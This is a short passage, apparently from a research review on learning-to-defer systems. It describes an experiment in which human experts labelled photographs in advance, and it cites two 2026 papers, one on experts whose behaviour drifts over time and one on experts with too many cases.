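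The people in this experiment had labelled the photographs in advance, so nobody had to wait for their answers and they could not get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is about experts who change over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is about experts with too many cases to handle.
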